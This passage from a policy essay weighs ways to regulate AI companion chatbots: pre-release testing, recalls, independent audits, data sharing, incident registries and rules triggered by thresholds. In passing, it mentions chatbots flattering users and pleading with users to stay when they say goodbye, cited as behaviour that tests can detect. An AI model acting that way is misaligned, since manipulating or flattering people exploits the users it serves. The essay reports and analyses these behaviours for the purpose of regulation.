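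For the fast product, a better rule can save more than an earlier one. If the rule removes half the harm, introducing it a year earlier saves $0.5 billion, while raising its effectiveness from 50% to 60% saves $1 billion. A government could justify waiting another year if it used the time to raise the rule's effectiveness above about 56%. This supports careful drafting, but only if officials use the year to improve the rule. British ministers spent much longer than a year waiting to see whether a loot box code would work.

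The result depends heavily on the harm per user, which nobody knows for chatbots. If each user of the fast product loses $5 a year instead of $10, its total harm with a half-effective rule falls to about $3.8 billion, slightly below the slow product's. The average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed, and a million people losing $10 each is very different from one death.

Benefits can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the feature that costs each user $10 also gives them $12 worth of comfort, and the rule reduces both in the same proportion. The rule then leaves users worse off each year, so adopting it sooner increases the loss. People who fear overreaction believe that many chatbot features are like this. The trials so far have found small average effects in both directions, so they can't rule this out.

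### Testing before release and recalls

If waiting for ordinary evidence is too slow, governments could require companies to produce some of it in advance. Bernstein wants companies to show before launch that a companion has working safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't replace human relationships. She models this on drug approval. She notes that American regulators send back over a third of drug applications with a list of problems to fix, and that most applicants who resubmit eventually win approval, so a refusal need not be permanent.

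Testing doesn't catch every safety problem, even for medicines. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new treatments that American regulators had approved between 2001 and 2010. For 32% of them, regulators later issued a new safety warning or the product was withdrawn. Trials are often too small or too short to reveal rare harms, and a chatbot trial would have the same problem.

The main objection is that approving a drug takes years, while a company may replace a chatbot several times in one year. If every version needed a long trial, people might be stuck with an old model that handles suicidal users worse than its successor. Showing that a companion doesn't displace friendships could take longer than the companion stays on sale. A much shorter test would cover behaviour that shows up at once, such as flattery, replies to a crisis and pleas for the user to stay. De Freitas and colleagues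 tested how apps respond to farewells with only 200 conversations per app.

Bernstein proposes a power to recall chatbots already on the market. Companies start most recalls of cars and medical devices themselves, partly because they know a regulator could force them to. Carmakers can now fix some defects with a software update, and a chatbot company could do the same for every user. But users may be upset when a companion's personality changes overnight, as Replika's customers were.

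Bernstein also argues that a ban on companions for minors is a recall, because a company could redesign its product and return to the market. That is a loose use of the word, since a recall normally follows evidence of a defect in a particular product, and a ban would also cover companions that nobody has shown to be unsafe.

### Audits and access to data

Independent audits could check whether a company's tests are honest. The best evidence on how to design them comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were instead assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to checks on some of their readings. Those auditors reported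 much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

This suggests that a law requiring audits may achieve little if the chatbot company can pick a friendly auditor. But pollution is easier to audit than a chatbot, because there is an agreed way to measure it and a legal limit. An auditor who finds that 9% of a chatbot's answers are flattering has no accepted standard to compare that with.

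Researchers could develop such standards faster if they had usage data. When British bookmakers finally shared their machine records, researchers produced the first studies in ten months. Bernstein argues that sharing data would not burden chatbot companies much, because they already collect it for their own purposes. Privacy is a more serious objection here than for gambling, because a year of conversations reveals much more about someone than a list of bets. Companies could publish totals, or let approved researchers run calculations without seeing the text, though outsiders would then have to trust that the company had counted correctly.

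To make companies cooperate, Orben and Matias suggest that officials should need less evidence to start testing possible remedies if a company obstructs independent research and hides its own safety tests. This would remove the advantage of keeping the data secret. It could also be unfair, since a company may have a good reason to refuse a particular request, and missing data is not evidence of harm. The proposal is easiest to defend for remedies that are simple to try, such as turning off notifications at night.

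### Incident reports

Orben and Matias also propose public registries where people can report harm from technology, as some people already report polluted rivers. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* explains that such registries appeal because people with an urgent problem feel dismissed when experts tell them to wait for more evidence. Bernstein would go further and require companies to report harm, because an agency that relies on volunteers may learn of a problem too late.

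Reports are most useful for harms too rare for a trial to detect, and drug regulators have often relied on them when withdrawing a medicine. But reports can't show how common a harm is or whether the product caused it. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A registry could therefore collect many of these cases without showing whether chatbots had made suicide more or less common.

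Regulators also have to act on the reports. American carmakers have had to send regulators regular data on deaths, injuries and complaints since the early 2000s. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the car safety regulator had not analysed its information properly and had missed signs of the faulty ignition switches in General Motors cars. A reporting law for chatbots would need to fund staff who can analyse the reports.

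### Rules that tighten automatically

A legislature could also set rules in advance that take effect when a measured harm or level of use passes a threshold. For example, a law might require a default time limit on a chatbot if more than 5% of its teenage users spent over two hours a day on it. Officials would not have to wait for a scandal or a new legislative majority before acting. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a simple threshold of this kind, with stricter duties for platforms that reach 45 million monthly users in the EU.

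The size of the benefit depends on how fast the product grows. In the illustrative calculation, a rule that started when the fast product reached 50 million users would take effect after two years instead of four. If it removed half the harm, it would save almost $0.9 billion. But the slow product would never reach that threshold, because it stops growing at 30 million users. A small companion app could also do serious harm with far fewer users. A threshold based on heavy use would catch more such cases than one based on size.

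American air pollution law provides some evidence that rules triggered by a threshold can work. Counties whose air exceeds a federal limit face stricter rules, and Chay and Greenstone (2005) found that pollution in the 1970s fell considerably more in those counties than elsewhere. But a threshold also gives people a reason to influence the measurement. Some monitors ran only one day in six, and Zou (2021) found, using satellite data, that the air was dirtier on the days they were off. A chatbot company could similarly keep teenagers' recorded use below a limit by counting users of uncertain age as adults, so someone outside the company would have to check the figures.

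Choosing the threshold would also be a political fight, which might delay a law meant to save time. One way to make agreement easier is to let the rule be loosened as well as tightened. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislators as they considered two chatbot bills, recommends reviewing a law's effects after it is passed. A state that combined a threshold with such a review could restrict a feature early and restore it if the harm turned out to be small, but legislators would have to specify in the law what result would lift the restriction.
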